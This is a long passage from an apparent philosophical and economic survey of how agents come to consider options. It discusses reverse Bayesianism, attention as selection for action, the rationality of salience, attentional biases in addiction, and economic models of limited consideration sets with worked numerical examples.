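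Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose a rule for this case in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (*American Economic Review*, 2013). When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it should keep the ratios between the probabilities of its old ones. Suppose the umbrella-carrier gave a dry day a probability of 0.7 and a rainy day 0.3, then realises that snow is also possible and gives it 0.1. The other two probabilities must now add up to 0.9, so keeping their ratio of 7 to 3 makes them 0.63 and 0.27. If the agent later rules out snow, ordinary Bayesian updating restores 0.7 and 0.3. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it reverses that update.

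Karni and Vierø also cover the discovery of new acts. In their model, a state of the world specifies what every act would lead to. With two acts, taking or leaving the umbrella, and two consequences, getting wet or staying dry, there are 2² = 4 states. If the agent thinks of a raincoat, there are 2³ = 8, because each old state splits into one in which the raincoat would keep the agent dry and one in which it wouldn't. Suppose the state "dry with the umbrella, wet without it" had probability 0.3. Under reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of the two new states that replace it must also add up to 0.3. But the rule allows any split between them, so it doesn't determine how likely the raincoat is to work, and an agent that follows it may still not know how good the new option is.

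Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (*Mind*, 2021) that the rule isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, your partner says she must work late, but you see her going into your best friend's house and become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. It seems reasonable to now think an affair less likely relative to their just being friends, which changes the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities.

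We can see why with some invented numbers. Suppose you began with a probability of 0.1 for an affair and 0.9 for friendship, and you gave a secret visit a 72% chance if there was an affair and a 2% chance if they were only friends. After you see the visit, the ratio of affair to friendship is 0.072 to 0.018, so an affair is four times as likely. Then you think of parties, a common reason for friends to pay secret visits that you had overlooked, and you raise the 2% to 12%. The ratio becomes 0.072 to 0.108, and friendship is now more likely.

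A defender of the rule could split the change into two steps. First you become aware of parties and keep the old ratios, and then you reconsider the evidence. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is compelling under its advocates' assumptions, but reply that growing awareness blurs the line between old and new commitments, so there is no general way to identify which beliefs you ought to hold fixed. I think they are right about examples like this one, where the new idea explains evidence you already had.

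Keeping the ratios between the old probabilities doesn't guarantee that the agent will rank its old options the same way. Suppose the agent has considered only Omega and ranks paying above refusing. It then thinks of Omega's opposite, No-mega, and gives it a probability of 0.4. All the probabilities that involve Omega shrink in proportion, as the rule requires. But the agent now ranks refusing above paying, as it would whenever No-mega's probability is above about 0.33. So an agent deciding whether to look for more possibilities can't assume that finding them will leave its ranking of existing options unchanged.

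### The "something else" option

An agent that expects surprises could include a placeholder for them. The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended in 1970 that scientists reserve some probability for a "catch-all" hypothesis, that none of the theories they have formulated is true. The umbrella-carrier could have reserved a probability of 0.1 for "some other weather" and moved it to snow after thinking of that possibility. By analogy, an agent could add "something else" to its list of candidates, to stand for all the available options it hasn't thought of.

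To rank the entry "something else", the agent has to give it a utility, but the entry doesn't describe anything the agent can do. If it ranks first, the agent can only respond by looking for more options, so the entry has to mean "keep looking". The value of looking depends on what the agent can expect to find. In the example with values between 0 and 1 and a fee of 0.02, an agent that starts afresh with the best stopping rule gets 0.8 on average after fees. It can therefore give "something else" a utility of 0.8 and act when something on the list is worth more. The agent can assign a utility this way provided it knows enough about the supply of options.

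Without that knowledge, the number reflects little more than hope or fear. In the later *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø model agents who expect to discover consequences they can't yet describe, and treat the value an agent places on such consequences as part of its preferences. The model can represent cautious or adventurous agents, but it doesn't establish how cautious an agent should be.

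Policies raise another difficulty, because the value of an entry for one situation can depend on the entries for others. In the LessWrong wiki's coin example, where the two answers must match, suppose the agent's policy is "$10 after heads, something else after tails". If *q* is the probability that "something else" is $10, the policy is worth 10*q* dollars. But *q* is likely to be low if the agent is looking for something better than $10. The agent could find the larger prize and still get nothing, unless it also changes its answer for heads.

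Reserving a place for unknown options can also stop an agent from ever acting. Suppose it believes that each hour of thought has a one in a million chance of revealing a plan worth 10 million units of value, and that each hour spent thinking loses 3 units. The expected gain from an hour is 10 units, which is more than the loss, so the agent should think. After 10,000 hours without success, it has hardly any reason to change its estimate, because even if the estimate is right, it had only about a 1% chance of finding the plan by then. So it should think for another hour, after which it will reach the same conclusion. A limit on thinking time would make it act, but its own calculation gives it no reason to set one.

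## Attention as the selector of options

When an agent decides to keep looking for options, which ones it finds depends partly on what it thinks about. If it needs another $80, for example, it might think about its friend, its bank or a coat it could sell. Several philosophers argue that attention selects the options, and that a theory of choice built only from beliefs and preferences leaves out this role of attention.

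### Many inputs and many responses

In *Attention as Selection for Action*, Wu describes what he calls the *Many-Many Problem*. An agent has many possible inputs and many possible responses, and must settle on one pairing in order to act. For example, if a football and a basketball are on the ground, you can kick either ball with either leg, but you can perform only one of these four kicks at a time. To kick, you need one ball to guide one leg. Wu holds that attention is the selection that solves this problem. A machine that sorts gumballs by size also selects, but it isn't attending, because it isn't an agent selecting something to act on.

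The problem is much larger in ordinary life. To kick a ball, you have to pick it out from the many objects you see and attend to its location rather than its colour. Thinking requires selection too. Someone deciding whether to live in Europe or America has to use what they remember about the quality of life in each and ignore what they remember about quantum mechanics.

Bratman's filter saves effort, so an ideal agent doesn't need it. Wu thinks that even an agent with unlimited powers of thought would need attention, because it still couldn't kick both balls with both legs at once. But such an agent could rank all four possible kicks by expected utility and perform the best, in which case it would select by ranking rather than by attention. Wu could reply that ranking is itself a mental act, and that the agent has to bring the kicks to mind, which is option generation, before it can rank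 them.

Solving the Many-Many Problem also gives the agent only an act rather than a policy. With ten objects and ten possible responses, the agent selects from 100 pairings, but there are 10^10 policies that assign a response to each object that might turn up.

On Wu's account, the agent's intentions make it select one pairing and not another. If you intend to kick the football, that intention biases the selection towards the football. In an online discussion of his view, Wu says that in voluntary attention, intention does what people usually credit attention with doing. This raises the same difficulty as Bratman's theory, because the agent facing Omega has no intention to pay.

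That discussion followed a challenge by Henry, in *Attention as Selection for Action* (a paper with the same main title as Wu's). If selecting is an action, it requires an earlier act of selection, which requires another, and so on. If it is a reflex, the agent plays no part in it, and so seems to play no part in the action either. Wu can answer that attention is part of an action, not something the agent does beforehand. Henry accepts that this avoids the dilemma but doubts that it leaves room for attending to something for its own sake.

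Henry also points out that the Many-Many Problem assumes the inputs exist before attention selects among them. He thinks attention helps to produce them. When two objects fall within the area to which a visual neuron responds, some neurons fire at a rate between their rates for each object alone. If the person attends to one object in order to act on it, the neuron responds as if the other were absent. Attending to one option may similarly make the others fade. That would explain how a person comes to consider fewer options, but it would not explain how they come to consider an option that was missing.

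### Wu's weaker claim

In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* (2024), Wu claims that if you select something to guide your response, you are attending to it. This leaves open whether there are other ways to attend. He no longer relies on the stronger claim that attention simply is selection for action.

Wu argues that experiments on attention already assume this. In one standard task, people hear two streams of speech and have to repeat one of them. Researchers take anyone who repeats it correctly to be attending to it. They even credit bees with attention because bees can respond selectively to a location.

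Critics reply with cases of selection without attention. When you come home and reach for the light switch while thinking about something else, you have selected the switch but don't seem to be attending to it. Wu answers that much attention is automatic and that people are poor at noticing it. For example, they move their eyes one to three times a second and are unaware of most of these movements.

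In *Seeing Circles*, Buehler denies that cognitive science accepts Wu's assumption. His main example involves the *attentional blink*, in which people who spot one target in a rapid series of images often miss another that follows soon after. In one experiment, people could still report which of two groups of circles had the larger average size at a moment when they would normally miss a target. The experimenters concluded that this judgment doesn't need focused attention. Wu replies that it uses a different kind of attention, which is spread over a whole group and isn't subject to the attentional blink.

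That reading fits what the experimenters wrote. But if every new case of selection counts as another kind of attention, it is hard to see what could refute the claim. Buehler (2018), in *A Dilemma for ‘Selection‐for‐Action’*, had already objected that Wu must either deny clear cases of something capturing our attention or count many inattentive episodes as attentive. The weaker claim avoids the first problem, because it allows attention that guides no response, but it still counts turning on the light as attentive.

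If Wu is right, an agent attends to every option it compares, because it must select a thought of that option to guide the comparison. Attention then distinguishes what an agent considers from what it knows. Wu makes a similar distinction when he answers the objection that countless background beliefs guide everything we do. He says that a belief we ignore is merely accessible, and that we attend to it only when we use it. The agent facing Omega may know that its friend lends money but never use that knowledge.

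But this doesn't explain why the agent uses one belief and not another. Wu (2025), in *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, writes that attention is what we are trying to explain and "is not an explainer". If so, saying that attention selects the options describes how options are generated but doesn't explain it.

### Attention as an order of priority

In *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, Sebastian Watzl describes attending as giving some mental states priority over others. For example, a person might prioritize seeing a cookie over feeling tired or remembering a plan. Priority comes in degrees, so a state can take up more or less of a person's attention. Watzl doesn't define attention by its role in action.

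He uses this to explain self-control. Christina has planned to go for a run after work and believes she should, but she stops outside a pastry shop and wants a cookie more. The philosopher Chandra Sripada set out the puzzle in 2014. If people do what they most prefer, Christina will eat the cookie and self-control is impossible, but if she doesn't really prefer the cookie, she doesn't need self-control. One solution is to posit a separate faculty, willpower, that can overrule her preferences.

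Watzl thinks she doesn't need such a faculty, because a preference leads to action only through attention. Her preference for the cookie draws her attention to how good it would taste and where it is in the window. But she can also prefer not to attend to those things, and if she acts on that preference by thinking about something else, her preference for the cookie no longer leads her to eat it.

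To see how this might work, suppose the taste of the cookie is worth 6 to Christina, its effect on her health −8, the effort of the run −3, and the fitness she gains 5. If she attends to all four, the cookie totals −2 and the run 2. If she attends only to the taste and the effort, the cookie totals 6 and the run −3. By shifting her attention, she can change which option looks better without changing how much any of these things matters to her.

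In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could eat one treat now or wait and get two. According to Watzl, children who repeated to themselves that they would get two cookies later gave in sooner, presumably because this kept them thinking about cookies. Children lasted longer if they thought about a fun activity, sang in their heads or attended to the cookie's shape, so simply trying hard to keep the goal in mind was a bad strategy.

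Watzl limits self-control to cases in which the agent is aware of both options, so his account mainly concerns how attention affects the agent's evaluation of them. But the children in Mischel's experiments sometimes had to think of a new option, such as singing to themselves. They waited longer when the experimenters told them about such strategies, and in those cases the new option came from another person.

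Watzl says that Christina's preference about what to attend to can work through attention without another preference to direct that attention, which avoids a regress. Picking up a coin requires you to move your fingers in a particular way, but you needn't have any preference about how they move. In the same way, attention can connect a preference to an action without the agent having chosen to attend in that way. This means that some attention goes where the agent never decided to send it.

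### Whether attention answers to reasons

Something is *salient* to you, in Watzl's sense, when you feel it draw your attention. A loud noise, a thought or an option can be salient. An option's salience affects whether and how early you consider it, how seriously you take it and how long you keep it in mind.

On a common view, salience is a brute cause, in that you end up reading a pop-up advertisement whether or not you have any reason to. Some critics of "nudging" object that moving an option to where people will notice it influences them without giving them a reason. An ideally rational agent would presumably neutralise such influences.

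In *The Rationality of Salience*, Watzl defends the opposite view, that you are rationally entitled to attend more to what is more salient to you, unless you have reasons not to or something is distorting your attention. This entitlement doesn't extend to choosing the most salient option or believing the most salient claim.

Watzl's main argument is that nobody could act without relying on salience. If you had to attend only to what you had most reason to attend to, you would have to search for those reasons. Searching takes attention, so you would first need reasons to search in one place rather than another. Thinking faster wouldn't help you begin. The regress of deciding how long to decide has the same form. An agent therefore needs a default, and people's default is salience. Watzl compares people to a blind man lost in the mountains, an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.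 The man follows a trail with his stick because he has no better way out, although the trail may lead him over a cliff.

One can object that this excuses our reliance on salience but doesn't make it rational. Watzl answers that if we had no right to rely on salience, we would have no right to do anything. He adds that we experience salience as a demand from our situation and already accept that this demand has some authority, much as Watzl's young son washes his hands when Watzl tells him to but not when a friend does. Since accepting an authority doesn't show that it deserves acceptance, Watzl also argues that salience evolved to direct attention to what serves our interests. Things tend to be salient if they are surprising, relevant to what we are doing or similar to something that rewarded us before. He admits that the step from this function to a rational entitlement needs a fuller defence.

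He allows two kinds of exception. You may have a reason to distrust a particular pull on your attention, or the pull may come from an irrational process. Both can weaken the entitlement by degrees. When salience misleads, it is often because an experimenter or a company has deliberately manipulated the environment or the person.

Learning can mislead attention without any manipulation. Anderson (2017) reviews evidence that things people associate with past rewards keep drawing their attention even when they know those things no longer benefit them. Pearson and Harris (2026), in *Attentional capture by signals of reward influences value-based decision-making*, also describe this bias as persisting when it is counterproductive.

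In the case of the agent with $20 in its wallet, Omega is extremely salient because it can predict people and has just asked for $100, while the friend standing nearby is not salient. By Watzl's claim, the agent is entitled to attend to Omega and so does nothing irrational. But this entitlement doesn't guarantee that the agent will notice its other options, and here it misses the option of borrowing from the friend.

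### Known reasons that go unattended

Addiction is a hard case for the view that following salience is rational by default. Many people with an addiction know that their drug use harms them and want to avoid the harm, yet they keep using. Burdman points out in *The role of attentional biases in addictive decision-making* that they usually decide to use the drug and know what they are doing, so the common explanation that they can't control themselves doesn't account for their choice.

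On Burdman's *attentional capture* account, reasons in favour of using come to mind more easily during deliberation and hold the person's attention longer. This makes it harder to keep the reasons against using in mind, and a reason that gets no attention has no effect on the decision. Burdman cites Sripada's 2025 work for the claim that how people allocate attention at particular moments of decision plays a crucial part in guiding what they do, and he applies this claim to the weighing of pros and cons.

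Even a moderate bias in which reasons come to mind can have a large effect. Suppose someone has one reason to use a drug, with a weight of 6, and two reasons not to, with a weight of 4 each. Her reasons favour abstaining by 8 to 6. The reason for using comes to mind 90% of the time and each reason against it 40% of the time, independently, and she uses the drug whenever the reasons she has in mind favour it. She abstains if the reason for using doesn't come to mind, or if both reasons against do, which happens 16% of the time. So she uses the drug on 0.9 × 0.84, or about 76%, of occasions. If each reason against came to mind 90% of the time, she would use it on about 17% of occasions.

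Her values stay the same throughout, and she responds correctly to the reasons she has in mind. Abstaining is on her list of candidates, but at the moment of choice she doesn't have in mind some of the reasons for it. Attention can therefore impair how an agent evaluates an option even when she has succeeded in generating it.

Burdman describes the evidence for this account as indirect, and he doesn't offer the account as a complete theory of addiction. People with addictions attend strongly to drug-related things they can see, and they tend to elaborate drug-related thoughts. Unwanted thoughts can also capture attention in other settings. These findings make it likely that attention is captured in the same way when people weigh reasons, but they don't show anyone failing to consider a reason they know during an actual deliberation and deciding differently as a result.

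Watzl can treat addiction as one of his exceptions, but he then needs a way to tell distorted salience from normal salience that doesn't depend only on whether the result is good. He cites the effect of past rewards as evidence that salience serves our interests, yet past rewards plausibly make the drug salient too, through the same kind of learning that helps someone spot ripe berries.

The person might also know that her attention is biased toward the drug, which gives her a reason to distrust her attention. But that reason helps only if it comes to mind when she is deciding, and because it is a reason against using, it is among the reasons she is most likely to overlook.

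### Rules about what to consider

Suppose she makes it a rule to think about her children whenever she thinks about using. A standing rule about what to consider in a certain kind of choice is an *attentional policy*. If such rules raised the chance that she considers each reason against using from 40% to 90%, they would produce the improvement in the example above without changing how much she cares about anything.

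People have attentional policies for different reasons. Someone who is short of money may check every price only because they have to. Someone else may always ask whether a job would leave time for friends, because they think friendship is part of living well. One proposal is that a person's values are attentional policies of the second kind. This makes values easier to observe, since we can watch what people check before they choose and notice when they start checking something new. The proposal is incomplete, though, because two people may consider the same things and weigh them very differently.

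Attentional policies can also add options to a list. For example, an agent that asks who nearby could lend it money whenever it runs short will think of its friend. Similarly, if whenever someone has predicted its behaviour the agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to, it will think of the policy of paying Omega. It need not have heard of Omega, because the rule applies to any prediction of its behaviour.

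A rule of this kind is also far easier to find than a complete policy. If ten considerations might bear on a type of choice, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to choose which to attend to, compared with about 10^308 policies for ten yes-or-no observations. But this calculation assumes that the agent already has a list of the ten considerations, and that list could be incomplete too.

An attentional policy is itself a policy about which mental acts to perform, although it usually covers only some situations. Something must therefore have produced it. That might have been a further rule, such as "review from time to time what you tend to ignore", but then we can ask where that rule came from. Attentional policies therefore explain how an agent thinks of borrowing, but not where the attentional policies themselves come from.

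The regress would be fatal only if the agent had to choose every attentional policy from a list of candidates it had already attended to. Watzl drops this requirement for the attention that connects a preference to an action, and we can drop it here too. Some attentional policies must then arise without the agent choosing them.

### Learning, habit and upbringing

Learning is the best documented of these ways. *Wu, Movements of Mind. Post 2* describes a study of how people look at X-rays. People without medical training looked mostly at features that stood out but had no medical importance. People with some training searched more widely, probably by following a rule. In experts, the abnormality itself grabbed their attention. They intended to search for abnormalities but didn't intend each eye movement. Features they had once needed a rule to look for had become salient. *Wu, Movements of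 Mind. Post 4* traces many of the biases that guide automatic attention to past experience.

Learning also needs some variety in what the agent considers, and mind-wandering may supply it. Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, argues that it helps people explore alternative goals and actions, although too much of it can unsettle the intentions they need for long-term plans. He also argues that mental mechanisms monitor and regulate mind-wandering, which makes it a guided form of learning.

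Variety helps most when a situation recurs. Suppose a useful consideration comes to mind by chance in 2% of choices of a certain kind. Over 100 such choices, the probability that it comes up at least once is about 87%, and if it helps, the agent may start to look for it. The agent meets Omega only once, so it would have to apply something it had learned elsewhere, such as looking for a lender when it is short of cash.

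Habit explains how a pattern of attention persists without a new decision each time. Watzl suggests that people could train themselves to think of salad whenever they see a cookie. This usually takes many repetitions, because deciding that something ought to be salient doesn't directly make it so. Because habits change slowly, they are useful when temptation comes, but bad ones also persist. Burdman was asked whether the biases in addiction might be habits of thought, and found the idea intriguing but left the question open.

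Even a deliberately trained habit of attention began with someone's idea of what to train, and a person's earliest habits usually come from a parent or teacher. A child who often hears "what if everybody did that?" may grow up considering policies where another child considers only acts. The child didn't choose to hear the question, and the parent probably learned it from someone else. This history goes back to people who thought of the question by chance, and to a salience system that natural selection shaped before anyone could ask it.

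## Economic models of choice from a partly noticed menu

An observer can see what an agent chooses but not which options the agent noticed. If someone who needs $80 sells her coat instead of borrowing from a friend nearby, she may prefer selling, or she may not have thought of asking the friend. On the standard economic theory of *revealed preference*, her choice shows that she prefers selling, because she could have borrowed and didn't, but that inference is sound only if she noticed both options.

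Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2009), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that a shopper is unlikely to consider every option in a supermarket that sells 285 varieties of cookies and 275 of cereal. In research they cite, shoppers typically compared three to eight products of a given kind. Marketing researchers call the products a shopper compares the *consideration set*, which is a list of candidates taken from an existing menu.

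If the consideration set could be anything, choices would reveal nothing about preferences, because we could explain any choice by supposing that the agent noticed only the option it took. Economists therefore restrict how the consideration set may depend on the menu and then ask what an observer could learn from the agent's choices.

### Attention filters

Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option the agent didn't consider leaves the consideration set unchanged. If Γ(*S*) is the set that the agent considers when the menu is *S*, then

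Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* without *x*) whenever *x* is not in Γ(*S*).

A rule with this property is an *attention filter*. Someone who reads only the first page of search results has one, because removing an item from the fourth page doesn't change what she sees. So does someone who doesn't know that a certain option exists. The agent then chooses the option it likes best among those it considers.

Suppose the woman who needs $80 could ask her friend, ask the bank or sell her coat, and we can observe what she does when some of these are unavailable:

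| Available | She chooses |
|---|---|
| friend, bank, coat | friend |
| friend, bank | friend |
| bank, coat | bank |
| friend, coat | coat |

She takes the friend over the bank, the bank over the coat, and the coat over the friend, so no single ranking fits her choices if she always notices everything.

With an attention filter, we can still learn something from a single reversal about both what she noticed and what she prefers. She asks her friend when all three options are available, but sells her coat when the bank closes. If she hadn't noticed the bank, its closing couldn't have changed what she considered, and she would still have asked her friend. So she noticed the bank, and since she asked her friend instead, she prefers the friend to the bank.

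It hasn't revealed where the coat ranks, because two explanations fit the table:

- She likes selling the coat best, then asking the friend, then asking the bank. When the bank is available, it makes her forget the coat.
- She likes asking the friend best, then asking the bank, then selling the coat. When there is no bank to make her think of loans, she forgets the friend.

We could choose between the two explanations by adding an assumption. Masatlioglu and colleagues call an attention filter *strong* if an agent who notices an option in a large menu also notices it in any smaller menu that contains it. That seems reasonable for products on a shelf, which compete less for attention when there are fewer of them. The woman noticed her friend when all three options were available, so under this assumption she also noticed the friend when the coat was the only other option. She sold the coat,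 so she likes that best. But the assumption rules out the second explanation, in which one idea brings another to mind, and people often come up with options that way.

Other choices can reveal more. Suppose she asks her friend when all three options are available, but chooses the bank when the only other option is the friend, and the coat when the only other option is the friend. Removing the coat changes her choice from the friend to the bank, so she noticed the coat and prefers the friend to it. Removing the bank changes her choice from the friend to the coat, so she also prefers the friend to the bank. She therefore likes asking her friend best, and must have overlooked that option in both pairs.

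### When other models fit equally well

The examples above show how to interpret choices with an attention filter, but they can't test whether people have one, because attention filters can explain every possible pattern of choice from three options. There are 24 ways to choose one option from each menu of two or three, and they reduce to four patterns if we ignore the options' names. In one, every choice follows a single ranking. In another, the choices from pairs form a cycle. In the other two, the choices from pairs follow a ranking, but the agent chooses its second-ranked or last-ranked option when all three are available.

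With four options there are 864 possible choice patterns, counted in the same way. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, report that attention filters can explain 324 of them, or 37.5%, while a single ranking with full attention explains only one. The attention-filter model therefore rules out the other 540 patterns, but an experimenter needs at least four options and choices from many menus to test it.

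Carpentiere and Petralia also prove that several theories that don't involve attention are equivalent to special kinds of attention filter. In one, people go through their options in a fixed order and keep the winner of each comparison. This theory explains exactly the same choices as a filter in which options compete in pairs for attention. A theory of temptation explains the same choices as a filter that depends only on the most salient options. Ordinary preference maximisation is equivalent to a filter that only the agent's favourite option affects.

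If two theories explain exactly the same records of choice, no record can show which is right. This is less of a problem for an economist studying what people prefer than for someone studying how options get onto the candidate list, because Carpentiere and Petralia find that some preference ranking always fits both the original theory and its attention-based equivalent. For example, a complete record of Christina's choices between cookies and runs might not show whether she was tempted or had stopped thinking about the run.

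### Noticing by chance

An attention filter always selects the same options from the same menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, instead give each option *a* a fixed probability γ(*a*) that the agent notices it, independently of the others. The agent takes the best option it notices, and if it notices none, it does nothing. The probability that it chooses *a* is therefore γ(*a*) multiplied by the probability that it misses every better option:

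P(*a*) = γ(*a*) × Π (1 − γ(*b*)), where the product runs over all options *b* that the agent prefers to *a*.

Suppose an agent has two options and notices each independently of the other, the better one 30% of the time and the worse one 90% of the time. It chooses the better option whenever it notices it, so 30% of the time. It chooses the worse one when it notices only that one, which happens 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time. In the remaining 7% of cases it notices neither and does nothing. An observer who assumed full attention would think the agent usually preferred the worse option.

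We can find the agent's true preference by removing one option at a time. Without the worse option, the agent still chooses the better one 30% of the time. Without the better option, it chooses the worse one 90% of the time instead of 63%. Removing an option changes how often the agent chooses the other only if the agent prefers the removed option, so we can infer the ranking from which removal has an effect. By contrast, under Luce's rule, an older model in which each option's share of choices is proportional to a fixed weight, removing either option would make the agent choose the other more often.

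With a third option, an observer can also calculate the noticing probabilities without knowing the ranking. If N(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the agent does nothing when the menu contains *a* and *b*, then

γ(*a*) = 1 − √[N(*a*, *b*) × N(*a*, *c*) / N(*b*, *c*)].

Suppose the agent notices the third option half the time. It then does nothing in 7% of choices between the first and second options, 35% between the first and third, and 5% between the second and third. The square root of 0.07 × 0.35 / 0.05 is 0.7, and subtracting this from 1 gives the correct γ of 0.3 for the best option.

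Manzini and Mariotti prove that if the model is true and we know the choice probabilities for every menu, only one ranking and one set of noticing probabilities fit them. We therefore learn much more than we would from an attention filter, but we rely on stronger assumptions. In this model, having the bank on the menu can't remind anyone of the friend, because each option has the same chance of being noticed in every menu. Manzini and Mariotti cite a study in which researchers could treat the chances of considering different product brands as independent, but ideas that come from one person's memory may be less independent.

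*Imperfect Attention and Menu Evaluation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2013) derives the same model from assumptions about how well off an inattentive agent is, together with the usual axioms of expected utility. The first assumption is that receiving the best option outright is better than choosing from a menu that contains it. The second is that adding a new best option to a menu makes the agent better off. The second can fail if the agent misses the new option and it also distracts the agent from other good ones.

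The resulting formula for the value of a menu shows how much an agent gains by noticing options more reliably. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of noticing the better option, worth 100, and a 90% chance of noticing the worse one, worth 80, while doing nothing is worth 0. The menu is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 80 = 80.4. Raising the probability of noticing the better option to 40% adds 2.8. Raising the probability of noticing the worse one to 100% instead adds 5.6, because the agent less often ends up with nothing. An agent that might otherwise think of no options may therefore gain more from reliably thinking of a mediocre one than from thinking slightly more often of an excellent one.

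### Paying for information

In these two models, the consideration set doesn't depend on the cost of learning about an option. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2016) starts from that cost. Its agent doesn't know how good each option is and decides how much to learn before choosing.

The penalty for learning depends on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty introduced by Claude Shannon. If the possible states of the world have probabilities *p*, the entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*. It is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. The penalty is λ times the average reduction in entropy, so λ is the penalty per unit of information. With two equally likely states, going from 50% to 90% sure of the true one carries a penalty of 0.37λ, and going from 90% to certainty adds nearly as much, 0.33λ.

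Now let μ(*s*) be the prior probability of state *s*, U(*a*, *s*) the utility of option *a* in that state, and P(*b*) the overall probability that the agent chooses option *b*. Write *z*(*a*, *s*) for exp(U(*a*, *s*)/λ), which increases steeply with utility when information is cheap. In the best strategy, every option *a* satisfies

Σ μ(*s*) × *z*(*a*, *s*) / [Σ P(*b*) × *z*(*b*, *s*)] ≤ 1,

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over options. The two sides are equal for every option that the agent sometimes chooses. If the left-hand side is below 1, the agent gives the option no consideration and never chooses it, even in states where it is the best.

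The test divides an option's transformed payoff in each state by the average transformed payoff of the options the agent uses, then averages these ratios over the states. An option that is usually poor can still pass if it is excellent in some state where the others do badly. An option that fails isn't worth the attention needed to learn when to use it.

Suppose the woman has three friends, exactly one of whom will lend her $80, and she has time to ask only one. She thinks the probabilities that each is the right friend are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and she can spend effort learning more before she asks. If a loan is worth about 0.69λ more to her than a refusal, *z* is twice as large for the right friend as for a wrong one. In problems of this kind, she considers the second most likely friend only if that friend has more than a third of the first two friends' combined probability, and the third only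 if that friend has more than a quarter of the total for all three.

The second friend has 0.3 out of 0.8, more than a third, so the woman considers that friend. The third has 0.2 out of 1, less than a quarter. Her best strategy is to ask the first friend 87.5% of the time, the second 12.5% of the time, and the third never, although there is a 20% chance that only the third would say yes. If the loan becomes twice as valuable, or information half as expensive, the threshold for the third friend falls to a sixth, and she sometimes asks that friend too.

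The thresholds are this simple only because exactly one friend will lend. When the values of the options are independent, a cutoff still exists, but it favours options with a chance of being very good, as the optimal search rule does. In one of Caplin and colleagues' examples, the agent considers a safe option when information is very hard to get, because it can choose that option without learning anything. It also considers the safe option when information is very easy to get, because it can choose it after finding that all the risky ones are bad. In between, it considers only the risky options. When values are correlated, no simple cutoff exists, and whether an option is considered at all depends on everything else on the menu.

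An observer can test Caplin and colleagues' model by watching what people choose in different states. If the model is right, each person will either choose a given option with positive probability in every state or never choose it. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, by contrast, every option has a positive chance of being chosen. Caplin and colleagues leave out the effort their agent would need to calculate its best strategy, so the regress of deciding how long to decide arises here as well.

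### A large experiment

In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) tested models of partial consideration with 12,297 choices by 2,135 people in the United States, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The options were five lotteries and a default of 12 tokens for certain. One lottery gave an equal chance of 50 tokens or nothing, and another an equal chance of 30 or 10. Each menu contained the default and at least one lottery, and the researchers used all 31 such menus.

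The researchers varied how hard the lotteries were to understand by changing the arithmetic needed to work out each prize. Participants had to add and subtract five two-digit numbers in the hardest version and three in the medium version, while the easiest version stated the prize directly. The default was selected in advance and never required arithmetic. Each person faced one or two menus at all three levels of difficulty and was paid for one randomly chosen task. Participants earned $1.09 on average for about four minutes' work.

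People chose the default more often as the arithmetic got harder. The arithmetic didn't change the lotteries or the payment, so people who considered every option should have chosen the same way at every level of difficulty.

The researchers compared several models, all of which allow different people to have different preferences:

- *Full consideration*: everyone considers every option.
- *Independent noticing*: people notice each lottery with its own probability, as in Manzini and Mariotti's model.
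- *Weighted sets*: every possible consideration set has a weight, and people consider one of the sets that fit the menu, with probability proportional to its weight. This model comes from Brady and Rehbeck.

The table gives, for each model, the probability that choices would fit the model at least as badly as the actual choices did if the model were true. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts against the model.

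| Model | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost | All choices together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full consideration | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| Independent noticing | 0.02 | not reported | 0.27 | 0.009 |
| Weighted sets | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Full consideration fits the choices quite well at each level of arithmetic difficulty separately, but only if people's preferences among the same lotteries changed when the arithmetic got harder. When Aguiar and colleagues required preferences to stay the same, the probability for full consideration fell below 0.002, while for weighted sets it was 0.66. This is the best evidence in the study that harder arithmetic changed what people considered rather than what they preferred.

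Weighted sets has a separate weight for each of 32 possible sets, so it is more flexible than independent noticing, which has only five probabilities. This flexibility gives it an advantage but can't fully explain its success, because another model with 32 weights failed when the researchers combined all the choices. In that model, people have a fixed category of lotteries they would consider and look at whichever of these are on the menu. Weighted sets passed tests that its rivals failed, although this doesn't show that it is true.

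Aguiar and colleagues then used weighted sets to estimate what people had considered when all five lotteries were available. When the sums took little effort, 91% considered all five, compared with 62% at medium effort and 21% at high effort. The share who missed the option they would have liked best rose from 3.8% at low effort to 17.3% at medium effort and 24.1% at high effort. These estimates depend on the model and on a standard assumption about people's attitudes to risk, because the researchers had no direct record of which sums people had worked out.

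The experiment found no sign of choice overload, in which people choose the default more often because a menu is larger. People chose every lottery, though some lotteries might never have been chosen if everyone had been rationally inattentive with the same preferences and attention costs. Rationally inattentive people who differed in their preferences or costs could still have produced this result, but Aguiar and colleagues didn't test that possibility.

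### From menus to policies

All these models start with a menu that the modeller can see, so they describe how an agent overlooks an option but not how it invents one. *Filtering Down to Size* (Emenuga, 2023) explicitly requires the consideration set to be part of the original menu. In the experiment, a participant who skipped the arithmetic could still see the lottery on the screen. The rationally inattentive woman's calculation includes a probability even for the friend she never asks.

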